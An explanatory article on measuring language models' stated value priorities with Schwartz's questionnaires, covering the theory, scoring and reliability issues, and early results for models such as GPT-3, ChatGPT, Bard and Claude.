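# Value questionnaires for language models: how stated value priorities are measured and how far the measurements hold

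## What is a stated value ranking?

A stated value ranking is a list of values, in order of importance, that researchers compute from a respondent's direct answers about what matters to them. Psychologists have collected such rankings from people since the 1960s, and today they usually use a questionnaire. The respondent rates how well each of a few dozen short statements fits them, and the researcher averages the ratings for the statements that belong to each value and sorts the averages. In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and have published the resulting rankings as descriptions of what the models value. Whether those descriptions are accurate depends on several assumptions that psychologists could take for granted, or had spent decades checking, because their respondents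 were people.

### Values, attitudes and moral judgements

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter Schwartz wrote in the early 2000s for the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Someone who values honesty, for example, values it at work, in sport and among friends. A value's importance is relative to the person's other values. Nearly everyone favours both success and kindness, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity and security at the expense of hedonism and stimulation. He argues that the trade-off among all these values guides the decision to go.

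An attitude, by contrast, has a particular object. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a survey in which more than 35,000 Europeans said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Their answers express an attitude. People who prioritized conformity and tradition tended to agree less, while those who prioritized universalism or hedonism tended to agree more, so attitudes carry some information about values. But attitudes also depend on current events. One well-known set of four questions sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The direction of the change depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time, so it is unlikely to reflect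 a change in people's guiding principles.

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong. Values can supply the standards for that verdict, but many have little to do with morality. Schwartz's list includes pleasure, wealth and an exciting life as well as honesty and social justice. Two people who rank values identically can still disagree about whether a particular lie was wrong.

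### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the ten into 19 narrower values. The table lists both versions in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

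| Value | Goal | Narrower values (2012) | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought; action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | undivided | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | undivided | between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | undivided | self-enhancement |
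| Power | status, control over people and resources | dominance; resources; face (public image) | self-enhancement, with face bordering on conservation |
| Security | safety and stability | personal; societal | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for custom and religion | tradition; humility | conservation, with humility bordering on self-transcendence |
| Conformity | restraint, keeping to rules, not upsetting others | rules; interpersonal | conservation |
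| Benevolence | welfare of the people one is close to | caring; dependability | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance | self-transcendence |

The order of the values is central to the theory. Neighbouring values have compatible motives. For example, pursuing success (achievement) tends to help a person gain authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Seeking success for oneself, for instance, tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's help (benevolence). Schwartz (2022) points out that a person can pursue both, but through different acts at different times. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others).

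The evidence for the circle comes from correlations. Schwartz analysed data from 64,271 respondents in 67 countries and repeatedly found roughly the same circle. He used multidimensional scaling, which places questionnaire items on a flat map so that items people rate similarly lie close together. The 19-value version was tested on fewer people, 6,059 in ten countries. Those analyses distinguished all 19 values and mostly confirmed the predicted order. Schwartz and his co-authors compare the arrangement to the colour circle, which can be divided into as many segments as the purpose requires.

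If the theory is right, anything that correlates strongly with one value should correlate less and less with values further around the circle. A German sample of 395 people fits this pattern quite well. Belief in discipline and obedience to authority correlated at .54 with conformity, about .3 with security and tradition, −.14 with benevolence, −.38 with universalism and −.40 with self-direction. The correlations then rose to roughly zero for stimulation, hedonism and achievement, and to .15 for power. Researchers can therefore test any new kind of respondent on more than its ranking of values, by checking whether its answers correlate with one another in the way human answers do.

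### The human order, and how to compare another with it

Individuals differ widely in their value priorities, but the averages of whole societies are surprisingly similar. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (Hanel, 2018) summarises a study by Schwartz and the psychologist Anat Bardi of samples from more than 56 countries. Benevolence ranked first, followed by self-direction and universalism; stimulation, tradition and power ranked last. Schwartz and Bardi attribute benevolence's top rank to its function of giving people an inner motive to cooperate.

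Researchers usually express the match between two rankings as a Spearman correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists. Suppose that one respondent's order is benevolence, universalism, security, achievement, power, and another's is universalism, benevolence, security, power, achievement. Four values have shifted by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Had the second respondent kept the first one's order except for exchanging benevolence and power, Σd² would be 32 and ρ would be −0.6. A complete reversal gives −1.

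A high ρ between a language model's value ranking and another respondent's can mislead in two ways. With 19 values, swapping the top two lowers ρ only from 1 to about 0.998, so two rankings can correlate almost perfectly and still have different values in first place. Human societies also widely agree that kindness matters more than domination, so any respondent that reproduces this common view will score fairly high.

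### Why psychologists trust human scores

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and its validity. Reliability means consistent measurement, and it has more than one form. Internal consistency is the degree to which items meant to measure the same thing receive similar answers. In a restaurant survey, for example, diners who call the waiter attentive should also tend to say that the service was prompt. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between results when the same questionnaire is given twice, as when a kitchen scale shows the same weight for a bag of flour on two different days. Validity means that the score reflects what it is supposed to reflect. A written driving exam may produce repeatable marks, but it is a valid measure of driving only if people with high marks drive better.

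The main weakness of Schwartz's questionnaires is their internal consistency. His Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes people and asks respondents to rate how similar they are to each one. In a sample of Israeli students who completed an early version, the usual coefficient (alpha, which approaches 1 when the items agree) ranged from .37 for tradition to .79 for hedonism. Schwartz defends this as a result of the design, because each value had only two to four items and he chose them to cover different sides of it. The power items, for example, include both wealth and authority. His defence is reasonable, but it also means that a score for a single value is rather imprecise.

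Retesting the same people gives better results. When Israeli students answered again after two weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at .66 to .88, depending on the value. For German students retested after six weeks, the correlations were .62 to .82. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews literature showing that a person's value hierarchy generally changes slowly, over years. The paper's own experiment, however, shows that scores can change from one hour to the next. In it, 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas, some after discussing them for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and some after reading a fixed text. Compared with the fixed text, the discussions shifted people's reported priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, and the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. Some change with context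 is therefore normal in human respondents too.

Schwartz himself raised a concern about validity, that people may profess values they don't act on. He therefore checked whether the scores were related to people's choices and behaviour. Among Israeli students, those who had chosen economics, accounting or business rated power at 3.54 on average, against 2.66 for humanities students, although the groups were small (47 and 36). In an Israeli sample of 200, domineering behaviour towards others correlated at .42 with power and −.36 with conformity. Among 3,210 South Africans, drinking alcohol correlated in the expected directions with hedonism (.12) and tradition (−.18), but only weakly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 18% for power and domineering behaviour and between 1% and 3% for the two alcohol correlations.

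Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared the whole set of values with common, recurrent behaviour in three studies. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. They suspect that norms explain the difference. Where everybody is under pressure to behave helpfully, people who care less about benevolence behave helpfully too, so the questionnaire score no longer distinguishes them from people who care more. Benevolence, the value people rank highest, is therefore among those whose ratings predict human conduct worst. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations found in earlier research as usually weak to moderate, and propose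 that they are stronger among people to whom the value matters more.

People's value scores are reasonably consistent when measured again, and they correlate with behavior somewhat better than chance, more so for some values than for others.

### A language model as respondent

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token or samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1, so lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens. Suppose a model's probabilities on a questionnaire item are 60% for the answer 5, 30% for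 6 and 10% for 4. Temperature 1 leaves these unchanged, and 0.7 makes them about 69%, 26% and 5%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer is 5 every time. A model that repeats its answers exactly at temperature 0 therefore hasn't shown the kind of stability that a student shows by giving similar answers six weeks apart.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its own earlier answers. If researchers present all the items in one window, the 40th answer can depend on the previous 39. Researchers can prevent this by opening a new window for each item.

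In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text from books, articles and websites. Developers then train it further to follow requests (commonly called instruction tuning) and to answer in ways that people approve of. Nearly all public chatbots have gone through both stages. The way a chatbot describes itself therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and a value questionnaire samples these self-descriptions.

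Finally, a user can add a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described person or character. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. With the plain instructions, the answers from repeated runs did not resemble those of a human population. When each run began with an instruction to answer as a person who holds a particular value, the models' average ranking and the correlations among their values both came close to human data, including the circular arrangement of values. Those models are now old, but Rahman and colleagues, in a 2026 literature survey, still describe such outputs as varying with wording and steering. They also cite studies in which a Western slant persists despite paraphrase, translation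 and changes of persona.

### Why the human evidence does not carry over

The figures that support human value scores are correlations across people. A test-retest coefficient of .8 for security means that people who rated it higher than others did in the first week mostly did so again later. The link between power and domineering behaviour could be measured because 200 people differed in both. A single model is one respondent, and three hundred runs of it are three hundred draws from one set of probabilities. Treating those runs as a sample of three hundred people requires an argument that variation among runs can be interpreted in the same way as variation among people.

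A deeper doubt is whether the word "value" refers to the same thing in people and in models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this the problem of construct equivalence. They use psychological terms for models only to name regular patterns in output, without claiming an underlying mental state. Schwartz based his ten values partly on the needs of living bodies, and it is not clear what a high rating for personal safety or pleasure would mean in a system without a body. The pattern in the output may still be real and useful, but it needs a different explanation from the human one.

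Another difference is that a model may well have seen the test in its pre-training text, along with explanations of how to score it, because Schwartz's theory and items have been in print for decades. Ye and colleagues warn that a model that has met test items in training (data contamination) may reproduce memorised patterns instead of revealing a trait. Schwartz could also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people's wish to look good did not distort their value ratings, but researchers cannot assume the same of a model trained on human approval of its answers.

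A model's ranking may still be meaningful, but researchers have to gather the evidence again for models by repeating and rewording the questions and by comparing the ranking with what the model does. A mismatch between the ranking and the model's behavior is called the value-action gap.

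## How is a questionnaire given to a model and scored?

Most studies use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has versions of 21, 40 and 57 items, the longest known as the PVQ-RR. One of the stimulation items reads "He likes surprises. It is important to him to have an exciting life." Respondents rate each portrait on a Likert scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers who give these items to a language model have to make decisions that don't arise when a person fills in the questionnaire on paper, and research teams have made them differently.

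### Adapting the instructions and pronouns

The printed instruction asks respondents to tick a box to the right of each description. A chatbot can't do that, so researchers rewrite the instruction. Rozen and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 6 "without elaborating on your reasoning", and the models returned only the scores. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS). They told each model to reply with one of the six answer phrases, word for word, and that any other response would be invalid.

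Instructions about the answer format make the answers easy to process, but they also make a model less likely to qualify its answer or decline to give one. They may also change the answer itself. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which such instructions changed the option that models chose.

Researchers must also choose which pronouns to use, because the PVQ has one version for men and another for women. Song and colleagues rewrote every item with "they". Rozen and colleagues used the male version in half of their runs and the female version in the other half. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Stick to your Role!* when they tested 21 models from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, without a persona. Neutral pronouns slightly change the text that psychologists validated. Using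 both versions keeps that text, but averaging the results hides any difference between a model's answers about "him" and about "her" unless the researcher also scores the halves separately.

### One item per prompt or the whole questionnaire

Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into one prompt, while Song and colleagues gave each item its own prompt. Kovač and colleagues also asked each item separately, but placed the same short simulated conversation before each of the 40 items, so that the items shared a context without influencing one another.

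When a single prompt contains all the items, their order can affect the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini answered a media survey in the roles of 1,144 described people. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in the same order, up to 14% of these personas changed their answer to an item. When they shuffled the items, up to 32% did. Shuffling also raised the average scores on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points. Because these rises were unequal, they can change a ranking, and they are large compared with the distances between values. In the human data that Rozen and colleagues use as a benchmark, the top five of the 19 values lie within 0.29 points of one another. The Korean items concerned media use, so the effect could be larger or smaller for value items.

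Asking each item in a separate prompt removes this problem but creates another. If only the random sampling varies between runs, the answer sampled for one item can't affect the answer sampled for another. The answers are then statistically independent, so the true correlation between any two items across runs is zero. To test whether a model's answers form Schwartz's circle, a researcher therefore needs either to put all the items in a single prompt or to vary something between runs that affects many items at once, such as a persona.

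In an intermediate procedure, the researcher presents the items in sequence and the model answers each as it comes. Rozen and colleagues compared this with the single prompt on two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. With the plain instructions, how closely the 70-billion-parameter model's ranking matched the human order differed significantly between the two procedures. In other conditions the difference was not significant, and neither procedure was consistently closer to the human order. They didn't try the intermediate procedure on the commercial models, where it costs more.

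### Getting an answer out of the model

*QSTN* (2025), which presents a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three ways to get an answer from a fixed set of options. The researcher can read the probabilities of the answer tokens, restrict the model to the permitted answers, or let it write freely and then classify the text.

Kovač and colleagues labelled the six answers A to F, ended the prompt with the beginning of an answer, and recorded whichever letter the model gave the highest probability. This takes little compute and needs no sampling, but it discards information. In the earlier example, where the answers 5, 6 and 4 had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the procedure records a 5. A researcher could instead record the average, 5.2, which would separate many items that otherwise receive the same score. Both methods need access to the probabilities,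 which commercial providers restrict. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. The first token can also be misleading, because a model that is free to write may start with "My answer is" or with a refusal.

Restricting the output is more common. Researchers can instruct the model to answer with a number, or they can use software that blocks every token that doesn't belong to a permitted answer. Blocking guarantees a usable answer, but it hides refusals. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of beginning a refusal, a 20% chance of answering 1 and a 10% chance of answering 2. If the software permits only numbers, the model answers 1 in two thirds of the runs and 2 in the rest, and the data look like a fairly firm rejection of the value.

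Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, restricted the answer less. They put questions from the European Social Survey, including the 21 PVQ items, to ten commercial models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The prompt requested a whole number on the scale but set no other format, and they used a set of rules to convert the replies to scale points. They checked the rules by hand on 127 replies that were not a single number, most of which were refusals or invalid answers, and found the rules 97.6% accurate.

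Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models of the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. For each method, they measured whether a model gave the same answer when they reversed the options or replaced the option texts with letters. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 when they read the first token's probabilities, 0.74 when they restricted the choice, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Letting a model reason before it answered didn't consistently help. The models were given descriptions of Americans and Germans and had to predict how those people would answer political questions. Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether the results hold when researchers study the model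 itself. Even so, reading the first token's probabilities is a poor choice for a value questionnaire, because the answers depend so much on how the options are presented.

Many recent models produce reasoning before the answer. Researchers have to remove it before extracting the score, since a program that searches the whole output for a number from 1 to 6 might pick up one from the reasoning instead of the answer. Song and colleagues read only the final message.

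### Order of the answers, and repetition

Models often choose an option because of its position or letter. To counter this, Song and colleagues presented each item twice, once with the answers ordered from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" and once in reverse, and averaged the two results. Kovač and colleagues shuffled the options into 50 different orders.

Averaging over orders cancels a position preference, but it doesn't recover the answer that the model would have given without one. A model that always chooses the first option scores 6 with the scale in one direction and 1 in the other, so it averages 3.5 on every item. All ten values tie, and its profile looks like that of a respondent with moderate views on everything. The researcher can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the scores from each direction separately.

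A researcher who repeats a question also has to decide how to combine the answers. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times at the providers' default settings and kept the most frequent answer. Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times, at temperature 0 and again at 0.7, and averaged the answers. Suppose a model answers one item with 6 in 11 of 20 runs and with 5 in the other nine, and answers another item with 6 every time. The majority vote is 6 for both, while the averages are 5.55 and 6. A majority vote always produces an answer the model gave, but it creates ties and hides how close the vote was. Wightman and colleagues therefore added analyses that account for the variation, and these supported their main results.

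### Refusals and answers that cannot be read

Current models still decline some questions. In Wightman and colleagues' study, refusals and invalid answers made up between 0.8% (Mistral Large) and 20.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of responses. These rates cover all the survey questions, including political ones, not just the value portraits. To compare the models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model had refused in all 20 attempts.

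*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, follows a stricter rule. Of its 216,450 records, 206,659 contain a number, so about 4.5% do not. For each questionnaire, the researchers kept only the models that had answered every item, then removed the items on which all those models agreed. Removing those items made sense because they were studying differences between models. It would be a mistake in a study of value rankings, because even if every model gives equal opportunities the highest rating, that rating still belongs in each model's universalism score. Dropping whole models also biases the sample toward those that most readily answer questions about themselves.

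If the researcher keeps the model and drops only the missing answer, the score depends on which item is missing. Benevolence has four items in the PVQ-40. A model that answers them with 6, 6, 6 and 5 scores 5.75, but if it refuses the last item, its score is the average of the other three, 6.00. Some researchers might instead count a refusal as "not like me at all", which is scored 1 and would lower the result to 4.75.

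A low rating can be a kind of refusal. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1 and examined the explanations that accompanied their ratings. On an item about success and impressing others, DeepSeek's explanation began "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini chose "a little like me", explaining that its developers and users judge its performance. Their achievement scores are hard to compare because DeepSeek answered the item as a question about personal ambition, while Gemini answered it as one about doing its job well.

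### Ratings, pairs and best-worst choices

In the PVQ, the respondent rates every item separately. The same is true of the older Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), where each item names a value and the respondent rates its importance as a guiding principle. A respondent can therefore give everything the top rating, and models come close to doing that. In Song and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B scored exactly 6.00 on five of the ten values in the PVQ-40. When Rozen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a person with a given name, at temperature 0, six of the 19 values had the same average to two decimal places.

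In a pairwise format, the respondent instead chooses which of two values matters more. Ten values make 45 pairs, and 19 make 171. The researcher ranks the values by how many comparisons each one wins. In a best-worst format, the respondent sees several values at once and picks the most and the least important. With four values, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A value's score is usually the number of times the respondent picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important. The psychologist Julie Lee and colleagues developed a best-worst questionnaire for Schwartz's values, and Rozen and colleagues used its short descriptions in their persona prompts.

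Forced choices can rank values that ratings would leave tied, but the ranking may not be informative. A model with no preference between benevolence and universalism still has to name one, perhaps whichever comes first in the prompt. Researchers can detect this by presenting each pair several times in both orders. Values can also still tie. If benevolence beats universalism, universalism beats self-direction and self-direction beats benevolence, each has one win. And because the total number of wins is the same for every respondent, forced choices can't show that one respondent cares more about everything than another does. Experiments are needed to determine whether forced choices describe a model's values better than ratings do.

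### From answers to a ranking

To score the PVQ, the researcher averages the answers that belong to each value and sorts the averages. The table shows four of the ten values for a hypothetical model that answered the PVQ-40. The model's average over all 40 items is 4.50.

| Value | Answers | Score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.75 | 1.25 |
| Universalism | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.67 | 1.17 |
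| Self-direction | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| Power | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | −2.17 |

If the model answers one of the benevolence items with 5 instead of 6, benevolence falls to 22/4, or 5.50. Universalism takes first place, and benevolence drops from first to a tie for second with self-direction. Rank correlations usually give tied values the average of their positions, so both receive rank 2.5. This one-point change in a single answer lowers the Spearman correlation between the old and new orders of these four values from 1 to about 0.63. The drop would be smaller with all ten values in the calculation.

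Centring means subtracting the respondent's mean rating over all items from each value score. Kovač and colleagues call this step crucial because Schwartz defines values by their relative importance. But centring can't change the order of one respondent's values, since it subtracts the same number from every score, so the last two columns of the table have the same order. Centring also leaves the order unchanged when scores are averaged over many complete runs.

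Centring matters when researchers compare respondents. Suppose a second model scores 4.75 on benevolence, one point below the first, and averages 3.25 over all items. After centring, the second model scores 1.50 and the first 1.25, so benevolence stands out more among the second model's values. In Segerer's data, ChatGPT 4o gave the highest ratings in all four regions of Schwartz's circle, which may reflect a general tendency to agree. If a model answers almost everything with 6, its average is also close to 6, and centring can't recover differences that would have required ratings above 6.

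Averaging also assumes that the steps between neighbouring answers are equal. Segerer avoided this assumption by using an ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between answers from the data. He estimated that the answer 2 covers about twice as much of the underlying scale as the answer 3, though with considerable uncertainty. He also included a separate term for each model's general level of agreement, which does much the same thing as centring.

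### What an average hides

Published rankings are often averages over several wordings, answer orders or personas. Suppose that benevolence scores 6.0 and universalism 5.0 with one wording, and the reverse with another. Both average 5.5, so the published result is a tie, which hides the wording's effect on which value comes first. A model that scored 5.5 on both values with both wordings would be much more stable but have the same averages. Kovač and colleagues averaged ranks instead of scores to estimate a model's neutral profile. This discards the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of three points.

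A ranking should come with either an interval for each value's position or a list of values that the data can't separate. One way to get the intervals is to compute the ranking separately for each wording and answer order, then report the range of places each value occupies in, say, 95% of the rankings, such as first to third for benevolence. A list of ties is simpler and serves most purposes. Without one, software may break ties arbitrarily. Song and colleagues disclose that this happened in one of their measures of agreement, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, when Qwen3-30B had five values tied at 6.00. The sorting routine put the five in a strict order, and the measure's formula then gave the first about 16 times as much weight as the fifth.

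In the hypothetical example, benevolence leads universalism by 0.08. Changing one answer by one point moves benevolence by 0.25 or universalism by 0.17, so the lead is smaller than the smallest possible change in either score. If we treat the items as a sample of all the portraits Schwartz could have written for these two values, the standard error of the difference is about 0.33, four times the difference. The data don't support any order among benevolence, universalism and self-direction, but power is clearly below all three. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few items. Even if 300 runs gave identical answers, and an interval based on them had zero width, the benevolence score would still depend on four items.

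## What do models answer on Schwartz's value surveys?

Schwartz and his colleagues have written several questionnaires for the same circle of values, and researchers have given four of them to language models.

| Questionnaire | Items and scale | Sample item | Values it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 value names, rated from −1 to 7 as guiding principles | "social power" | the ten basic values |
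| PVQ-40 | 40 portraits, rated from 1 to 6 | "He strongly believes that people should care for nature." | the ten basic values |
| PVQ-21 | 21 portraits, rated from 1 to 6 | "It is important to her to be rich." | the ten basic values, with two items each (three for universalism) |
| PVQ-RR | 57 portraits, rated from 1 to 6 | "It is important to him to form his views independently." | 19 narrower values, with three items each |

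The SVS and the PVQ-RR both have 57 items, but their answer scales differ. SVS respondents can rate a value −1 to show that they oppose it, while the PVQ-RR has no answer for outright opposition. Two of its six answers express dissimilarity and four express degrees of similarity. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) attribute this design to the social desirability of values. People rarely reject a value altogether, so the scale has more room for degrees of approval.

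The European Social Survey's PVQ-21 numbers its answers in the opposite order, with 1 for "very much like me", and researchers reverse them before scoring. Most values have only two items, so changing one answer by one point usually moves a value's score by half a point, compared with a third of a point in the PVQ-RR.

Most of the rankings discussed below come from the PVQ, but the SVS also appears in recent work. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark for cultural values, lists a 2026 study in which Zhang and Han used the SVS to collect more than 50,000 observations from 30 models by ten developers. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used the SVS to check whether models told to answer as people from particular cultures had adopted those roles. It grouped the items into seven cultural orientations, such as harmony and hierarchy, instead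 of the ten personal values.

### What a portrait item asks of a model

People can easily judge how much they resemble the PVQ-40's portrait of somebody who wants to be rich, because they have earned and spent money and perhaps wished for more, but a language model has no money. Other portraits describe a man who tries to do what his religion requires, one who wants his country to be safe and one who really wants to enjoy life, and none of these has an obvious counterpart in a chatbot. The portrait of a man who wants to help the people around him does have one, because developers train chatbots to help their users.

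A low rating may therefore mean only that the portrait doesn't apply to the model. Differences in how well the portraits fit a chatbot could raise benevolence and lower power, hedonism and tradition even if the model had no priorities among them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because self-direction usually ranks high too, and somebody who likes to be free to choose his own activities isn't much like a chatbot.

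Researchers have handled the problem in different ways. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, kept close to the original, asking the model how much each person "is or is not like you" and telling it to answer even if it wasn't completely sure. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected that style. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used five versions of the instructions, each revised by a different model. One refers to how the model generally responds to users, and another to its reasoning patterns and principles. A third tells it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, and a fourth mentions "personal feelings or subjective experiences".

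These are different questions, and a model could reasonably answer them differently. It might rate the portrait about following rules a 6 when asked what its developers wanted, since developers do want chatbots to follow rules, but a 3 when asked to answer as an individual with feelings. Huang and colleagues average over all five versions, so their ranking mixes answers about the model's habits with answers about an imagined inner life.

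### The first results, from 2022 and 2023

Miotto and colleagues gave the PVQ-21 to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT. They put each item in a separate prompt and tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting 100 answers per item at each temperature above 0. GPT-3 rated nearly everything as important. On average, benevolence scored 5.95, universalism 5.92, security 5.87 and self-direction 5.84, while conformity scored lowest at 4.51. The high scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer 1 regardless of the item, since the survey's reversed scale turns an answer of 1 into a score of 6.

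They then repeated the survey with each prompt containing the earlier items and GPT-3's answers to them. The scores spread out and the order changed:

| Value | Separate prompts | With earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 |
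| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 |

When the prompt included GPT-3's earlier answers, security fell from third place to ninth and stimulation rose from eighth to fourth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.56. Miotto and colleagues prefer the second ranking because it is more coherent. GPT-3 endorsed both tradition and novelty without its earlier answers, but rated all three conservation values between 2 and 3 with them. That is a fair argument for using the second procedure to simulate a person filling in a form. But each answer may have followed the pattern of the ones before it, so the coherence doesn't show that the second ranking reflects GPT-3's actual values.

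This study's human averages rank stimulation fourth among the ten values and security last, whereas Schwartz and Bardi's review found stimulation near the bottom. Some numbers may have been printed in the wrong columns, which would explain the discrepancy. The study's claims about how GPT-3 differs from people on particular values therefore can't be relied on.

Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write about the PVQ-RR items instead of rating them, though the study is often cited alongside such rankings. The prompt was "Elaborate on:" followed by an item, run five times for each of the 57 items. They then counted the words in the replies that appear in a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms. Universalism came first with 1,385 words, followed by self-direction with 1,285 and benevolence with 1,095. Tradition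 came last with 322.

Much of this ranking follows from the study's design, even though it looks like a typical value ranking. The PVQ-RR has nine items for universalism (three for each of its narrower values) but only three for tradition. Replies to the three tradition items contained 208 tradition words, and replies to each set of three universalism items contained hardly more universalism words, between 203 and 243. Universalism and self-direction words also appeared often in replies about other values, but the most common ones included "society" and "individual", which could appear in an essay on almost any topic. Fischer and colleagues found little evidence of explicit bias. They mention a possible slight lean towards universalism, which they say may reflect what people in general rate highly. Their study is better evidence that ChatGPT could write about a given value without drifting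 to another, because the replies to each value's PVQ-RR items contained more of that value's words than of any other value's.

### Four chatbots and 49 cultural groups

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues returned to ratings, giving the PVQ-RR ten times each to Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the centred scores with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using the median of the groups as the benchmark for each value.

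All four chatbots scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face (protecting one's public image). All but GPT-3.5 scored above it on self-direction. Security scores were mostly below it. On benevolence and conformity, some chatbots scored above it and some below. These comparisons with people don't show how each chatbot ranks the values. Since people put benevolence first, a chatbot can have benevolence among its top values and still score below the human median.

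The paper's chart of these differences shows t values, each difference divided by its standard error. Ten runs of a chatbot can give very similar scores, which makes the standard error small and the t value large. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.2 above the median with a standard deviation of 0.1 across its ten runs, and another scores 0.6 above it with a standard deviation of 0.6. The first gets a t of about 6.3 and the second about 3.2, although the second differs from people three times as much.

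Hadar-Shoval and colleagues measured reliability by calculating alpha over all 40 runs of the four chatbots together. Alpha ranges from .74 for tradition to .97 for stimulation, compared with .37 to .79 for Schwartz's Israeli students. These high alphas show that a value's items distinguish the chatbots in similar ways, but not that the items correlate within any single chatbot. If one chatbot rated all three stimulation items 2 in every run and another rated them all 4, alpha for the pooled runs would be 1, but it couldn't be calculated for either chatbot alone because its answers never vary.

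They also split each chatbot's runs in half and found good agreement between the halves, with an intraclass correlation of .85 (1 would be perfect agreement) and a 95% interval from .63 to .94. They describe this as a test of the mean score of the 57 items. Centring subtracts that mean, so the result gives little evidence about whether the order of values was stable.

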